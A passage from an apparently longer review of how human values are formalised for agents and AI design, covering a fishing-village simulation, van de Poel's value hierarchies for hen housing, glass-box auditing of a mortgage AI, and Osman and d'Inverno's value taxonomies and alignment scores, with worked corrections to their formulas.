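Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, in *Simulations with Values*, put Schwartz's values at the top of such trees and added the circle, which van der Weide's model had left out. Their agents live in a simulated fishing village, where they choose jobs, donate money, and organise or attend events. The researchers think goals and norms govern most daily behaviour, and that values matter mainly in larger decisions, such as changing jobs.

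Each abstract value has an importance between 0 and 100. The circle limits the combinations an agent can have. With the researchers' preferred setting, the importance of neighbouring values may differ by at most 20 points, and the limit rises by 20 with each further step around the circle. The importances of opposite values must add up to between 90 and 110. An agent that gives universalism 70 must therefore give power, its opposite, between 20 and 40.

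Each abstract value has concrete values below it, and those have actions below them. In the tree for jobs, the concrete values under universalism are unity with nature, social justice and care for the weak. An agent can serve universalism by working as a fisher, a captain or a caretaker for the elderly. Every concrete value has the same importance as the abstract value above it, so an agent cannot care more about nature than about social justice, although the modeller can remove a branch from that agent's tree. Osman and d'Inverno use the reverse rule, in which a parent's importance comes from its children.

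Importance alone does not determine what an agent does next. Heidari and colleagues give each value a tank, whose level represents how well the agent has satisfied that value recently. The tank drains by 5 units at every time step, and there are four steps in a month. The agent attends first to the value with the highest priority:

priority = 100 × (importance − level) / importance

Importance thus acts as a threshold. A value has positive priority when its tank is below that threshold and negative priority when the tank is above it. (The selection formula printed in the paper picks the lowest priority, but its text says that agents serve the highest first, and the example here follows the text.)

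The researchers ran the village with two sets of importance. Consider an agent who is about to choose a job, with tank levels invented for illustration:

| Value | Tank level | Importance, universalism setting | Priority | Importance, power setting | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 42 | 70 | 40 | 30 | −40 |
| Self-direction | 40 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Tradition | 45 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
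| Power | 15 | 20 | 25 | 80 | 81 |

In the universalism setting, the agent looks for a job that serves universalism and may become captain if that job is free. In the power setting, she looks for a job that serves power and may again become captain, because that job is in both value trees. She takes the same action for a different reason, and only the tank of the value she set out to serve fills.

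An action raises the level by (100 − importance) × σ, where σ is larger for actions with more impact. The value of σ is 1 for a job, 2 for organising an event, and 0.2 for attending an event or making a decision about donating. The captain's job adds 30 to universalism in the universalism setting, but only 20 to power in the power setting. Every tank loses 20 a month, so an agent with an importance of 80 for power can only keep her level steady through her job. To raise it, she must also do something else, such as organising a commercial event, which adds 40.

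### What changed between the settings

Both simulations ran for about 1,000 steps, or roughly 21 years. In the universalism setting, the village almost always had a captain and as many fishers as it could take, and villagers served universalism by donating to the council. In the power setting, the village had fewer fishers, and villagers organised as many commercial events as the rules allowed.

The change in the other jobs was less obvious. Factory work serves tradition, and work outside the village serves self-direction. Each of these values had an importance of 50 in both settings. With universalism high, the numbers in the two jobs fluctuated but remained roughly balanced. With power high, more people worked outside the village than in the factory. Heidari and colleagues explain that fewer fishers meant less fish to process and so fewer factory jobs. Changing the priority of some values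 therefore altered how villagers acted on others, through the village economy.

The simulation can show that the mechanism runs and that changing priorities has traceable effects, but not that people choose jobs this way. In what they call qualitative validation, Heidari and colleagues checked whether the model reproduces expected relationships between variables. They did not compare its output with data from a real village. They also wrote the trees themselves and used the same ones in both settings, so the comparison shows the effects of changing priorities, not of people interpreting values differently.

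The effect of a value depends heavily on the tree beneath it. As an example of an expected relationship, they say that a society that cares more about universalism should be less likely to harm the environment. Yet in their simulation, universalism increased fishing, because the tree counts fishing as a way to connect with nature. Their reported results cover ages, jobs, events and donations, but not what happened to the fish population. A modeller worried about overfishing might have kept the same ten values, removed "fisher" from the universalism tree, and found that the same change in priorities reduced fishing.

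### Do values fit a fixed hierarchy?

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* contains an objection to the whole approach, which is that human values are contradictory and changeable, and that value systems are elastic and depend on context instead of forming a rigid hierarchy. The survey cites earlier work for this but does not test it. It still uses its own three levels of values, with the higher ones constraining the lower, and leaves out the values of individuals, which Schwartz measures.

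The objection is strongest against a fixed order of priority. Someone who always put universalism before power would do nothing for power until universalism was fully satisfied. In the fishing village, though, a villager's most urgent value changes as her tanks drain and fill, even though the importance she gives each value stays the same.

An objection to universal values is harder to answer if it concerns what the values mean. The natural reply is that only the lower branches of the value tree need to vary. Heidari and colleagues allow each agent to have a different part of the full tree. In one of their examples, two people care about the environment. One buys an electric car because it has lower emissions in use. The other thinks the chemicals in the batteries make electric cars worse than petrol ones, and takes public transport. They share universalism and the concern for nature beneath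 it, and differ only in the actions they attach to that concern. The same action can also serve different values, as when one person plays a sport to win and another plays it to be with friends.

This reply works well for differences between people, but less well for one person whose interpretation changes between home and work. She would need a different set of branches for each setting, much as a flat list needs different weights. The reply also doesn't help if the upper levels vary, and the survey answers about health suggest that some may. Approaches that let communities revise their taxonomies drop the assumption that the upper levels are fixed.

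The reply could also make the theory too easy to defend. If a modeller may attach any action to any value, no behaviour could count against the claim that everyone shares the same ten values. The circle ought to limit this, but in Heidari and colleagues' model it restricts how important each value can be to an agent, not which actions the modeller may put beneath it. Their job tree places "captain" under both universalism and power, which are opposites, even though they say that an action which promotes one value can hardly serve its opposite.

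## Values translated into norms and design requirements

The modellers who built the fishing village could place fishing under universalism without defending the link. Engineers may have to defend such links, because the people who buy, regulate or live with a product may ask why it has certain features. In his 2013 chapter *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, Van de Poel offered a tool for answering them, a values hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom.

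A norm in this hierarchy is usually a goal for the design, such as "hens should have enough living space". The middle level therefore states what the product has to achieve, whereas in the privacy example it contains interpretations of the value, such as confidentiality.

### From animal welfare to square centimetres

The chapter's main example is housing for laying hens. On van de Poel's account, the designers of battery cages (small wire cages stacked in rows) first aimed at economic efficiency, and their requirements covered egg production per hen and how efficiently hens turned feed into eggs. Animal welfare became a public concern later, but a cage builder cannot measure "welfare". Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, helped supply the middle level, the norms, by identifying what hens need. These norms were that a hen should have enough living space, a nest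 to lay in, a perch to rest on, and somewhere to scratch and take dust baths.

Governments then turned the norms into requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on a lecture by van de Poel, gives two requirements for living space: at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of that area. A floor of 450 cm² is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. A 1999 EU directive banned these cages from 2012, but still allows "enriched" cages and barns. The table adds figures for both from the campaign group Compassion in World Farming and from Compassion in Food Business' *Welfare Potential by Production System for Laying Hens*.

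| Norm, for the sake of animal welfare | Battery cage | Enriched cage | Barn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough living space | 450 cm² per hen | 600 cm² of usable space per hen | 1,111 cm² per hen |
| A nest to lay in | None | A nest in the cage | One nest box per 7 hens |
| A perch to rest on | None | 15 cm per hen | 15 cm per hen |
| Somewhere to scratch and dust-bathe | None | Some litter material | Litter over at least a third of the floor |

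The living-space norm is the same in all three columns, while the figure beneath it more than doubles.

### Specification and "for the sake of"

Van de Poel calls the downward relation "specification", and it adds content that the upper item lacks. To get from "enough living space" to "600 cm² of usable space per hen", someone has to choose a unit, a quantity, a definition of "usable" and the kind of housing to which the rule applies. Those choices draw on ethology and on judgements about how much welfare is worth paying for. The step is not a deduction, because two people could accept the same norm and consistently defend different figures.

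Each requirement in a value hierarchy exists for the sake of a norm or value above it, which is the reason for the requirement. The RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, gives such reasons alongside its housing standards. One standard requires at least one nipple drinker per ten hens, and never fewer than two, so that birds have ready access to water. The "for the sake of" relation runs in only one direction, so if farmers install drinkers for the sake of welfare, they can't also pursue welfare for the sake of installing drinkers. But confidence in a requirement can still lead someone to accept a value. For example, she may come to count animal welfare as a value partly because she is already sure that hens need room.

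No one can deduce the reason from the requirement alone, either. A farmer who cared only about output would install drinkers too, because thirsty hens lay fewer eggs. Someone working upwards from an existing product therefore has to ask what each feature is for, and may get more than one answer.

This relation resembles the chain of means and ends in which Miriam valued vaccination as protection against flu, but van de Poel also allows it to hold between a value and something that is part of that value. Drinkers help keep hens healthy, while the ethologists regard dust-bathing as part of a hen's welfare.

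On van de Poel's view, someone who cares about animal welfare but rejects the figure of 600 cm² may have made a different judgement. The importance of welfare justifies the figure only if the steps in between are adequate. Some later writers describe the method as stricter than it is. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) presents design for values as aiming at a "systematic and reliable deduction" of requirements from an abstract value, which would mean that anyone who accepted the value but rejected the figure was making a mistake in logic.

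### When a specification is adequate

Van de Poel sets two criteria for translating a value into norms. Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together must be a sufficient one. Each design requirement should then make its norm more specific about where it applies, what it aims at or what people must do.

If the barn's 1,111 cm² per hen is enough living space, the requirement meets its norm, and that norm is an appropriate response to animal welfare. But hens in larger and more varied housing may injure one another by pecking, and damage to the keel, or breastbone, can also become more common. The design can therefore fail the value of animal welfare even though the requirement meets its norm, because none of the four norms in the table concerns injury.

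A designer could add a norm that hens should not injure one another, and meet it by trimming their beaks. Compassion in Food Business lists trimming as permitted in cages, barns and free-range systems, though not on organic farms. Trimming may reduce pecking wounds, but it also removes part of a hen's beak, so it is hard to describe as serving her welfare. A requirement therefore has to be checked against the value as well as the norm directly above it.

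The gap can also appear after a product is in use. At the 2018 lecture, the audience discussed efficient light bulbs. Each bulb met its requirement, but the bulbs saved less energy than expected because people responded by using more lamps. Van de Poel acknowledged that designing for values often means looking beyond the product, and thought that for whole systems, assessing values would probably be harder than specifying them.

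### Checking an AI system from outside

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) applies the same chain to auditing AI. An auditor often cannot inspect how a system reaches its decisions, because the system is too complex to explain or its owner keeps the details secret. The paper therefore defines the lowest-level requirements entirely in terms of inputs and outputs, so the same checks can apply to a neural network and to a set of handwritten rules.

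"Governance by Glass-Box" describes a method with an interpretation stage and an observation stage. In the interpretation stage, people translate values into norms and norms into requirements. The links down from values to requirements take the form "X counts as Y in context C", which comes from the philosopher John Searle, and the links back up use van de Poel's relation "for the sake of". Because the context is part of the statement, the same system can be judged differently in different countries. In the observation stage, an auditor checks whether the system meets the requirements by monitoring it, simulating it or using formal proof.

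The researchers illustrate this with a bank that uses an AI system to decide on mortgages.

| Value | Norm | Condition to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness between bank and customer | Customers who can afford a mortgage should get one | The system grants the loan if monthly payments are below 30% of expected income |
| Fairness between bank and customer | The bank should not risk losing its money | The system grants the loan if it is below 70% of what the property would fetch in a forced sale |
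| Fairness between customers | Similar customers should get the same decision | Decisions match for customers in the same five-year age bracket whose incomes are within $100 a month and whose loans are within $5,000 |
| Privacy | The bank should learn no more than the tax agency does | The inputs contain no other personal data |

Consider a customer who expects to earn $4,000 a month and would pay $1,100 of it, or 27.5%, toward the loan. Refusing her would break the affordability norm. If she would pay $1,400, or 35%, the bank may lend or refuse, because the norm only forbids refusing customers whose payments are below its limit. Now suppose the loan with the $1,100 payment is for 95% of the property's forced-sale value, so she passes the affordability test but fails the loan-to-value test. The bank must lend if passing either test is enough, but may refuse if she has to pass both. Aler Tubella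 and colleagues treat the choice between "and" and "or" as part of what fairness means in that context.

They don't claim that these are the best norms, and the rule about similar customers shows how a specification that seems faithful can go wrong. Suppose three people in one age bracket want the same loan and earn $3,000, $3,090 and $3,180 a month. The first two must get the same decision, and so must the last two, so all three must be treated alike even though the first and third incomes differ by more than $100. With enough customers in between, the bank would have to treat the poorest and richest people in the bracket alike. The rule also wouldn't protect two customers with identical finances if their ages, 39 and 40, put them in different brackets.

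Aler Tubella and colleagues discuss the related difficulty of deciding how tightly the box should constrain the system. A cap on mortgage interest of 1.5 times the central bank's rate allows 6% when that rate is 4%, but no interest when it falls to zero. Setting the rate at two percentage points above the central bank's avoids that problem, though they suspect it may be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Some requirements also take much more work to check than others. An auditor can apply the 30% rule to one application at a time, whereas comparing each of 10,000 decisions with all the earlier ones takes about 50 million comparisons.

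According to the paper's abstract, the glass box guarantees that a system inside it adheres to the value. Elsewhere, the paper describes compliance with the requirements as an approximation of compliance with the value, and the age brackets suggest that this weaker claim is right. The bank is hypothetical, so the example shows how to construct a glass box but not how well one works.

### Recent uses

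*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain and automates part of the checking. Its case is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. The value of autonomy leads to a goal about consent, which leads to tasks such as obtaining consent. Software translates the tasks into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that", and a second program searches the rules for conflicts.

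The program found a conflict that arises when a patient switches to partial consent while the system is tracking her vital signs outdoors. One rule then requires the tracking to stop, and another requires it to be under way within 300 seconds of its start, so the system can't follow both. Because each rule comes from a named goal, the engineers could trace the conflict to the goals of adjusting to the patient's consent and monitoring her health. The program doesn't decide which goal should take priority, and the researchers leave that to negotiation among the people affected.

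Checking for conflicts also won't show whether a rule captures the value. As worded, the consent goal limits monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised. The formula beside it forbids unauthorised sensors only when her consent status is "full". Taken alone, it would forbid nothing for a patient who had given partial consent, who needs the restriction most. Other rules may close this gap, but a reader can find it only because the researchers wrote the goal both in words and as a formula.

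*From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) uses evidence about what people want to set design requirements for a proposed AI tool for assessing wildfire risk in Los Angeles County. The researchers grouped participants' concerns into nine value dimensions. For each dimension, they recorded the findings behind it, the design requirements, and the harms that may result if designers ignore it, which give a reason for each requirement. The requirements remain provisional because the researchers wrote them and plan to revise them with participants and test them on prototypes.

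*How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) found that designers treated values as hierarchical but did not work straight down from values to design details. They noticed conflicts only once they were dealing with concrete materials and technical limits. This is some evidence against completing the hierarchy before building anything. It fits fairly well with van de Poel's own advice to move up and down the levels repeatedly and test prototypes.

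### Rival specifications of one value

Value hierarchies are useful because developers make value judgements even without them, usually where others can't see. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, observed that guidelines too often describe values in vague language, which developers then have to interpret and may interpret inconsistently. A hierarchy records each interpretation so that others can dispute it. Van de Poel thinks this matters most when a design affects people other than its designers, because in a democracy those people should be able to see which judgements have been made on their behalf.

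But people can still disagree about judgements once they are visible. Savory argues in *Laying hen welfare standards* that the developers of battery cages meant to improve the health of hens, and that cages have more advantages than disadvantages while the alternatives have the reverse. Compassion in Food Business rates barren cages as bad, barns as better and free range as best. Both sides claim to be specifying animal welfare. Requirements that keep hens in small, clean groups look adequate if welfare mainly means health, but not if it mainly means being able to behave naturally, and no cage can satisfy both sides.

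Van de Poel accepts that people can reasonably defend more than one specification, but argues that the hierarchy shows where they disagree. If each side draws its own, a comparison may show that they disagree about what the value means, a norm, a requirement, or how to trade one value against another. They may even agree on requirements while disagreeing about the values behind them. Savory and the campaigners, for example, could probably agree on the number of drinkers.

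The Delft Design for Values Institute's report points out a weakness in this answer. Van de Poel distinguishes specification from conceptualisation, which means clarifying what a value means in general, but his three-level diagram leaves out conceptualisation. The disagreement about hens seems to be about conceptualisation. The report proposes adding it as a fourth level, between values and norms. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, likewise warn that people often overlook how conceptualisation affects the requirements. The fourth level would improve the diagram, but only by recording the disagreement more accurately.

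The freedom to choose a specification can also be abused. When two values conflict, van de Poel suggests, among other things, trying other adequate specifications until the requirements are compatible. An egg producer who finds barns expensive could respecify animal welfare as animal health and keep the cages. The hierarchy would make this change visible, but it could not rule it out if health is a defensible conception of welfare. Choosing between adequate specifications requires a further method, such as a vote, a regulator's decision, or a computation that selects norms by how well they serve a group's values.

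The method also does not address whether a product should be made at all. Someone at the 2018 lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should refuse to design battery cages. Van de Poel agreed that the question is morally important but said his approach does not cover it.

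## Value taxonomies that change with context

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) keep competing specifications of a value in one structure and let each community decide how much each specification counts. A specification that one community ignores remains in the structure for others to use. The longer version, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, uses the same definitions and also includes the algorithms.

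Their running example is uHelp, an app for finding help among people one knows, such as someone to cover a shift at work or lend chairs for a party. Fairness emerged as an important value when the researchers discussed the design with potential users. For a community of single mothers in Barcelona, it meant that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. The researchers then spoke to a community whose volunteers support older people. Under the mothers' rule, an older man who needs his shopping done every week and never volunteers would be unfair to the others. The second community wanted people like him to feel free to ask, and took fairness to mean that the volunteers share the work evenly.

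### A graph of labels and properties

Osman and d'Inverno define a value taxonomy as V = (N, E, I). N is a set of label nodes, which name concepts such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", and property nodes, which hold the testable properties. E is a set of arrows from more general concepts to more specific ones. I gives each node's importance as a number or leaves it undefined. Developers can choose the scale, which in the uHelp example runs from −1, for a value the community opposes, through 0, for indifference, to 1, for utmost importance.

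For uHelp, the taxonomy of fairness looks like this:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - Property p₁ compares a member's requests for help with her offers
      - Property p₂ compares her requests with the times others chose her to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - Property p₃ checks that volunteers have roughly equal numbers of tasks
    - Fitting reward

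"Fitting reward" means that more demanding tasks should earn more. The researchers added it to enrich the example. It has no property beneath it, so a program cannot yet assess it.

The two properties under balanced give and take show how a grounding can change while the concept above it stays the same. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app first used only p₂. It would then stop some members from asking for help even though they had repeatedly offered it and never been chosen. Adding p₁ gives them credit for their offers.

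The structure is a directed acyclic graph, meaning its arrows have a direction and no path along them leads back to its starting point. If paths could loop, a concept could be more general than itself. Osman and d'Inverno don't require the graph to be a tree because they want to allow a concept to have two parents. In their example, equal treatment is a more specific concept than both social justice and equality, which Schwartz lists under universalism. In a tree, equal treatment would have to appear twice, and a modeller could give the two copies different importances by mistake. Allowing two parents would also let hedonism belong to both of its higher-order groups on Schwartz's circle.

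Property nodes cannot have children, because Osman and d'Inverno find it odd for a computable condition to be more general than an abstract concept. One property could sensibly be placed above another if it included the other, but software would have to check that it did. Someone would also have to decide whether a property's depth should affect its weight.

### Why importance is an average

Osman and d'Inverno call the importances in a taxonomy coherent if every parent's importance is an aggregate of its children's. They want the aggregation to meet three conditions:

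- Under symmetry, the order in which the children are listed makes no difference.
- Under idempotence, if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
- Under monotonicity, raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Suppose three children have importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If all three were 0.2, the parent's importance would also be 0.2, by idempotence. Raising two of them to their actual values cannot lower the parent's importance, by monotonicity, so it is at least 0.2. Similarly, starting with all three at 0.8 and lowering two shows that it is at most 0.8. Under these two conditions, a parent's importance always lies between the smallest and the largest of its children's. Symmetry ensures that no child has a privileged position. Osman and d'Inverno cite a result by the mathematician J.-L. Marichal that functions of this kind are averaging operators.

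The ordinary mean, the median, the minimum and the maximum all meet the three conditions. Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice to whoever implements the model and use the mean in their own examples. They point out that Schwartz also calculates the importance of a broad value by averaging the items beneath it.

Using the mean causes problems in a taxonomy that is supposed to grow. Suppose a community gives reciprocity an importance of 0.8, and reciprocity is the only reading of fairness in the graph. Fairness then also has an importance of 0.8. If another community adds a second reading, which the first community considers irrelevant and sets to 0, fairness drops to 0.4 for the first community, although its members have not changed their minds. The maximum would have stayed at 0.8. The mean can also hide strong opinions. A community that gives one reading 1 and opposes another at −1 gets 0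 for fairness, the same as a community that is indifferent to both.

### Filling in missing importances

People rarely provide a number for every node, so the longer paper includes an algorithm that fills in the gaps. It starts with the most general concepts, works downwards, and repeats until a pass adds nothing new. At each node it applies one of these rules:

| What already has a number | What the algorithm does |
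|---|---|
| The parent and all its children | Checks that the parent equals the children's mean, and stops with an error if it does not |
| The parent and all but one of its children | Gives the last child whatever number makes the mean correct |
| The parent, with several children missing and no numbers below them | Divides what remains equally among the missing children |
| All the children but not the parent | Gives the parent the children's mean |
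| Some of the children but not the parent, with no numbers below the rest | Gives the mean of the known children to the parent and to the missing children |

In other cases it waits, because numbers further down may settle the question on a later pass.

Suppose the volunteers who support older people give p₃ an importance of 0.9. The balanced division of labour has no other child, so it gets 0.9 too. Fair treatment has one child with a number and another, fitting reward, without one, so the last rule gives 0.9 to both fair treatment and fitting reward. The volunteers never expressed a view about rewards, but the taxonomy now records them as caring a great deal about them. Osman and d'Inverno describe the calculated numbers as "possible coherent importance measures", and an app should probably present them as guesses.

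The second rule can produce numbers outside the scale. If a parent has an importance of 0.9 and one of its two children has 0, the algorithm gives the other child 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, but the maximum is 1. Its error check misses this because 1.8 and 0 do average 0.9. No permissible number would work here, since with one child at 0 and the other at no more than 1, the parent can have at most 0.5. The fault is in the algorithm, not in the definition of coherence, and a range check would fix it. The shorter paper only refers to the algorithm, while the longer one prints it without a range check.

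Concepts with two parents cause a further difficulty, because whether the taxonomy is coherent can depend on which parent the algorithm handles first. Suppose social justice has an importance of 0.8 and equality 0.4. They share one child, equal treatment, and each has one other child of its own. None of the three children has a number yet, and each number takes effect as soon as the algorithm assigns it. If the algorithm handles social justice first, equal treatment and the other child of social justice both get 0.8. Equality's other child must then get 0, and the taxonomy is coherent. If the algorithm handles equality first, equal treatment gets 0.4, and the other child of social justice needs 1.2, which is off the scale. A tree avoids this problem because no child has two parents.

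### One graph, different communities

Osman and d'Inverno define a context by a set of conditions, and a system is in that context when all of them hold. A context-based taxonomy keeps the nodes and arrows of the general taxonomy but has its own importances, written I_c for context *c*, which do not have to agree with the general ones. If a community needs a reading that the general taxonomy lacks, someone adds it there first, so that every other community can use it. A community sets the importance of any reading it has no use for to 0.

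In the method that Osman and d'Inverno describe, the community starts with the property nodes, because people may find it easier to judge concrete conditions than abstract concepts. The algorithm then fills in the nodes above. These are the importances for two uHelp communities:

| Property | Volunteers supporting older people | Single mothers, revised |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, requests compared with offers | 0 | 0.8 |
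| p₂, requests compared with times chosen | 0 | 0 |
| p₃, equal division of tasks | 0.9 | 0.7 |

At first, the mothers care only about fairness as give and take. Once the other community's reading of fairness is in the general taxonomy, they notice it, like it and adopt it alongside their own. The two readings came from discussions with real communities, but in the longer paper this change of mind is an assumption, and the numbers seem to be illustrative too.

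Numerically, this is the same as how flat lists handle context, since three properties in two contexts take six numbers either way. The graph also records that p₁ and p₃ express different readings of the same value, which is how the mothers could come across the second reading under a heading they already cared about. A person who interprets fairness differently at home and at work can likewise use one graph with two sets of importances. Someone still has to determine those importances. The algorithm calls a function that returns a property's importance in a given context, but Osman and d'Inverno leave its design to future work.

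### The alignment score

To compute an alignment score for an entity *e*, which can be a person, a program, a community or a set of norms, Osman and d'Inverno suggest

A(e, V_c) = Σ I_c(p) · sd(e, p) / n

where the sum runs over the property nodes, sd(e, p) is the degree to which the behaviour satisfies property *p*, and n is the number of property nodes. The label nodes do not appear in the formula, hence the objection that a machine needs only the properties.

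Their example is a mutual-aid community that encourages members to volunteer and has rules for spreading tasks evenly. It satisfies p₁ to a degree of 0.5 and p₃ to a degree of 0.9. The importance of p₁ is 1 and that of p₃ is 0.5, so these are not the numbers in the table above. The score is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 / 2 = 0.475

Both papers give this result, but it depends on counting two properties when the taxonomy has three. The mothers set the importance of p₂ to 0, and a separate algorithm then removes properties with zero importance, along with any branches that lead only to them. Osman and d'Inverno call this pruning optional and present it as a way to make a large taxonomy easier to read, but it also changes the score. By their own definition, a context-based taxonomy keeps every node of the general one. If p₂ remains, it adds nothing to the sum and 1 to the count, so the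 score falls by a third, to 0.95 / 3, or about 0.317.

The longer version does not resolve this. It describes the average as covering "all relevant properties", which might be meant to exclude p₂, but it keeps the same definition and still calls pruning unnecessary.

Pruning also affects the importances of concepts higher in the taxonomy. According to both papers, the concepts above p₃ in the taxonomy for older people's volunteers inherit its importance of 0.9. That is correct if the algorithm works on the pruned graph, which has a single branch. In the full graph, reciprocity gets an importance of 0 from p₁ and p₂, fair treatment has 0.9, and fairness gets their mean, 0.45. The printed procedure fills in the importances before it prunes, so it would give fairness 0.45.

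Osman and d'Inverno could make pruning compulsory, but the score would then jump whenever an importance reached exactly 0. In the example, it would go from about 0.32 with p₂'s importance at 0.01 to 0.475 with it at 0. A better repair is to divide by the total importance instead of the number of properties, as their term "weighted average" normally implies. The example then gives 0.95 / 1.5, or about 0.633, whether or not p₂ remains in the graph, and a tiny importance for p₂ barely changes the score. A community that fully satisfied both properties would score 1, instead of the 0.75 the printed formula gives. Since importances can be negative, the divisor should be the sum of their absolute values.

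The divisor can change the result when someone compares communities that have different numbers of properties or requires a minimum score. When a community compares two policies under the same taxonomy, the divisor is the same for both, so it doesn't affect which one ranks higher.

The longer version also mentions an alternative that multiplies each property's contribution by the number of paths leading to it from above. A property under equal treatment would count twice, once through social justice and once through equality. The upper levels would then affect the score directly. But a fully satisfied property with an importance of 1 could contribute 2, so this alternative would also need a different divisor.

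### A property that rewards asking

The mothers wanted to discourage people from taking more help than they offered. In both papers, the property that is supposed to express this is

p₁: requests / offers > 1

A member satisfies this condition if she asks for help more often than she offers it. The formula for her degree of satisfaction has the same problem. It subtracts 1 from the ratio and, if the ratio is above 1, divides the result by the largest possible ratio minus 1. With a maximum ratio of 5, three members would score as follows:

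| Requests | Offers | Ratio | Meets p₁ as printed? | Degree of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | No | −0.8 |

The member who mostly takes gets the best score. Osman and d'Inverno cannot intend this, because their definition of a taxonomy includes offering help more often than asking for it as an example of a property. In the longer version, they repeat the inequality and explain that a larger ratio means higher satisfaction, so the error is more than a misprinted sign. The printed definition of p₂ has the same fault.

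The reversal affects the worked example too. With a maximum ratio of 5, a satisfaction of 0.5 would mean that members ask for help three times for every offer, and encouraging them to volunteer would lower the score. If offers were divided by requests instead, 0.5 would mean three offers for every request, but someone who asked as often as she offered would still get 0, which seems harsh for a property under "balanced give and take". The score should peak when requests and offers are equal if the community wants balance, but if it only wants to prevent greed, anyone who offers at least as much as she asks for should score well.

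The formula for p₃ correctly gives a higher degree of satisfaction when tasks are distributed more equally. It measures how far the distribution is from an equal one. Suppose four volunteers do 7, 5, 5 and 3 of 20 tasks. Two tasks, or 10% of the total, would have to change hands to give everyone five. If the community tolerates differences of up to 20%, the degree of satisfaction is 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. It would be 1 if the division were equal, and negative if the difference were above 20%. The formula counts tasks without considering how hard they are, though a property under fitting reward might eventually account for difficulty.

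Osman and d'Inverno expect users to agree on the concepts and engineers to write the properties, so the mothers could approve "balanced give and take" without seeing the inequality. If an app showed them how the three members in the table score, they would have a good chance of catching the error.

### Asking doctors what the values mean

Osman and d'Inverno are also working with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The hospital starts with four established principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting patients' decisions) and justice (distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly). Three doctors agreed that justice mattered most at their hospital, followed by non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. Discussions with doctors also produced three values the hospital had not listed: cost efficiency, pain control and quality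 of life. Software can turn a ranking like the doctors' into numbers, which is useful because people often find it easier to rank values than to say numerically how important each one is.

The ranking does not determine what each principle requires for a particular patient. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2024) chose a medical protocol and set out a plan for specifying the values formally. They hope the resulting tools could help staff decide when to follow or break a protocol and hospital boards decide when to change one. A companion paper, *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024), describes how to find out what the principles mean to clinicians.

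Osman (2025) reports in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that the researchers are compiling patient cases, each consisting of the patient's state, an action, and how the patient's state changed afterwards. For each case, doctors record whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of the four principles. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate formulas and keeps the ones that fit best, will then look for formulas that reproduce the doctors' answers. Osman describes the user study as still under way.

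Learning the formulas makes sense because experts can have several formulas for the same idea. Economists, for instance, measure income inequality with the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. Learning them also reduces the risk of an engineer writing a condition backwards, since a reversed formula would contradict most of the doctors' answers. But the method fits one formula to the whole group's answers, so it will work best if the doctors largely agree.

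*Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that would use the results. It learns clinicians' definitions of the principles, compares the possible actions for a patient, and builds a protocol from the actions that best serve all the principles together. The protocol can only be as good as the definitions, which depend on the clinicians' annotations.

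### Training firefighters in a simulation

Values also differ between fire services. According to *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025), many services in Ecuador emphasise self-sacrifice, whereas the Catalan Fire Brigade makes firefighters' own safety a core value. New recruits bring their own values too. The researchers have built a simulation intended to show trainees which values their decisions serve.

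In the simulation, one firefighter faces a fire in a block of flats. Five variables describe the situation: the intensity of the fire, the number of people still inside, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter understands the scene, and her health. Together they allow 400 states. She can take five actions, and each gets a score between −1 and 1 for professionalism and another for proximity. The researchers chose these two values, which also appear in the work on learning weights, with members of the Catalan brigade. Professionalism here includes protecting firefighters, and proximity means responding quickly to the community's needs.

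At the start, the fire is moderate, four people are inside, the equipment is not ready and the firefighter knows little about the building. Evacuating someone immediately scores 1 for proximity, while preparing the equipment scores −0.1. But if she goes straight in, the first rescue leaves her moderately injured and the second incapacitates her. The exercise then ends with two people still inside and a total proximity score of only 2.

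Compare two more careful plans, assuming that the fire does not spread by itself and the scores simply add up:

| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Find out about the situation | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Contain the fire, in two steps | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Or suppress it aggressively, in one step | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Evacuate four people, one at a time | 4.0 | 4.0 |
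| **Total with containment** | **7.1** | **3.8** |
| **Total with aggressive suppression** | **6.1** | **3.9** |

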